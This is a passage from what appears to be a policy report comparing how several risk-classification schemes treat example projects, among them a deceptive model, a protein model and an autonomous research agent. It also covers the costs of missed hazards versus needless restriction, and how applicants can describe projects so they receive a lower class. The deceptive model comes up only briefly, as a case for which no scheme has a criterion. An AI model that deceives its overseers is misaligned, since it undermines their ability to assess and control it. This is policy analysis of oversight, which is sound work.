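| Future of Life Institute's risk tiers (systems) | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Probably tier 3, or tier 4 if the underlying model exceeded the limit on computation |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (new pathogen data) | Doesn't apply | Level 3 for the data, none for the model | Doesn't apply |
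| EU research exemption (purpose and stage) | Exempt | Exempt at first; **no clear answer** once anyone can download it | **No clear answer:** in-house use may count as putting the agent into service |

The schemes come closest to agreeing on the deceptive model, but only because none of them has a criterion for a model's tendency to deceive. This omission matters little for a small, isolated model, but it would matter for a powerful one with internet access.

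The schemes disagree about the protein model mainly because they classify different things. The Biosecurity Data Levels classify data by what a model could learn from it, so the measurements fall in the second-highest level. The risk tiers classify the system, and expert performance at one narrow task counts as a single strong property, whether the task is predicting the weather or the spread of a virus. The treaty restricts work on general abilities, so it doesn't cover this project, and none of China's three listed activities describes it. If the team had used only published data, even the Biosecurity Data Levels wouldn't apply.

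The agent is the hardest case to classify. Under the treaty, the class depends on the research, but the agent chooses its own research. It might clean up a dataset on Monday and on Tuesday find a way to train general-purpose models with a tenth of the computation. The company couldn't have declared Tuesday's experiment in advance. The risk tier stays the same from day to day because it is assigned to the system. Classification under China's list depends on the setting, and the EU exemption depends on whether operational use has begun.

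Averaging these classes or going with the majority would be a mistake. The protein model gets one high class and several low ones, and the high one is the most informative because it comes from the only scheme designed for that danger.

### Missed hazards and needless restriction

A committee that wrongly restricts a safe project will hear complaints from the researchers, but one that approves a dangerous project may not learn of its mistake for years, if ever. Greene and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that American review committees approve nearly all projects. The approval rate alone can't show whether the projects are safe or the committees miss risks. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that British research funders began screening grant applications for potential misuse in 2005, but that little was said publicly about how anyone carried out such assessments.

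Other factors can lead people to restrict work needlessly. In the study by Hanif and colleagues, some of the ethics specialists tended to classify every AI system as prohibited. The students who rated biology projects recommended more precautions than the experts, possibly because they were less aware of the delays and costs.

How much of each error to accept depends on what the errors cost. If *p* is the chance that a project is dangerous, restriction is worthwhile when:

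*p* × cost of a missed hazard > (1 − *p*) × cost of needless restriction

If missing a hazard is 50 times as bad as restricting a safe project, restriction is worthwhile whenever *p*, the probability that a project is dangerous, is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A project with a 3% chance of being dangerous would be restricted even though it is almost certainly harmless. A scheme that mostly restricts harmless projects may therefore be working as intended. If missing a hazard is only twice as bad, restriction is worthwhile only when *p* is above 1 in 3.

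Two reviewers can agree that a project has a 3% chance of being dangerous and still choose different classes because they accept different levels of risk. Reviewers should state the probability and the acceptable risk separately. More evidence could resolve a disagreement about the probability, but the acceptable risk is a policy question that an individual committee probably shouldn't decide for itself.

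### Projects described to get a lower class

Most schemes rely on the applicant's own description, which makes them easy to game. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* instructs assessors to start with the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider". The Georgetown participants also had only a short description to work from, and their answers varied more when it didn't mention a specific use.

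The protein team could truthfully present its model as a tool for designing vaccines. The company could truthfully call its agent a productivity aid for engineers and leave out that it works unsupervised for days. A team could also stay below a threshold without lying by dividing its project into smaller parts. Researchers naturally describe what they hope to achieve, so an honest application can look much the same as a calculated one.

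One remedy is for reviewers to write their own account of what a stranger could do with the results, then classify that account. Greene and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers specify which harm they have in mind and how it would happen. They also recommend that committee members form their opinions privately before the discussion, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway everyone else.

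Another remedy is to rely more on facts that an outsider can check, such as the amount of computation, the source of the data, and whether an agent can reach the internet. These facts are harder to misrepresent, but they are cruder measures of danger.

Regulators could measure both inconsistency and gaming by sending a random sample of projects to a second committee that doesn't know the first one's decision. For some of these projects, an independent scientist could rewrite the applicant's description from the full research plan. If the rewritten projects were consistently placed in higher risk classes, applicants would be understating their risks, whether or not they meant to. An institution with 200 projects a year that sampled one in twenty would need only ten extra reviews, though several institutions would have to pool their results to draw reliable conclusions.
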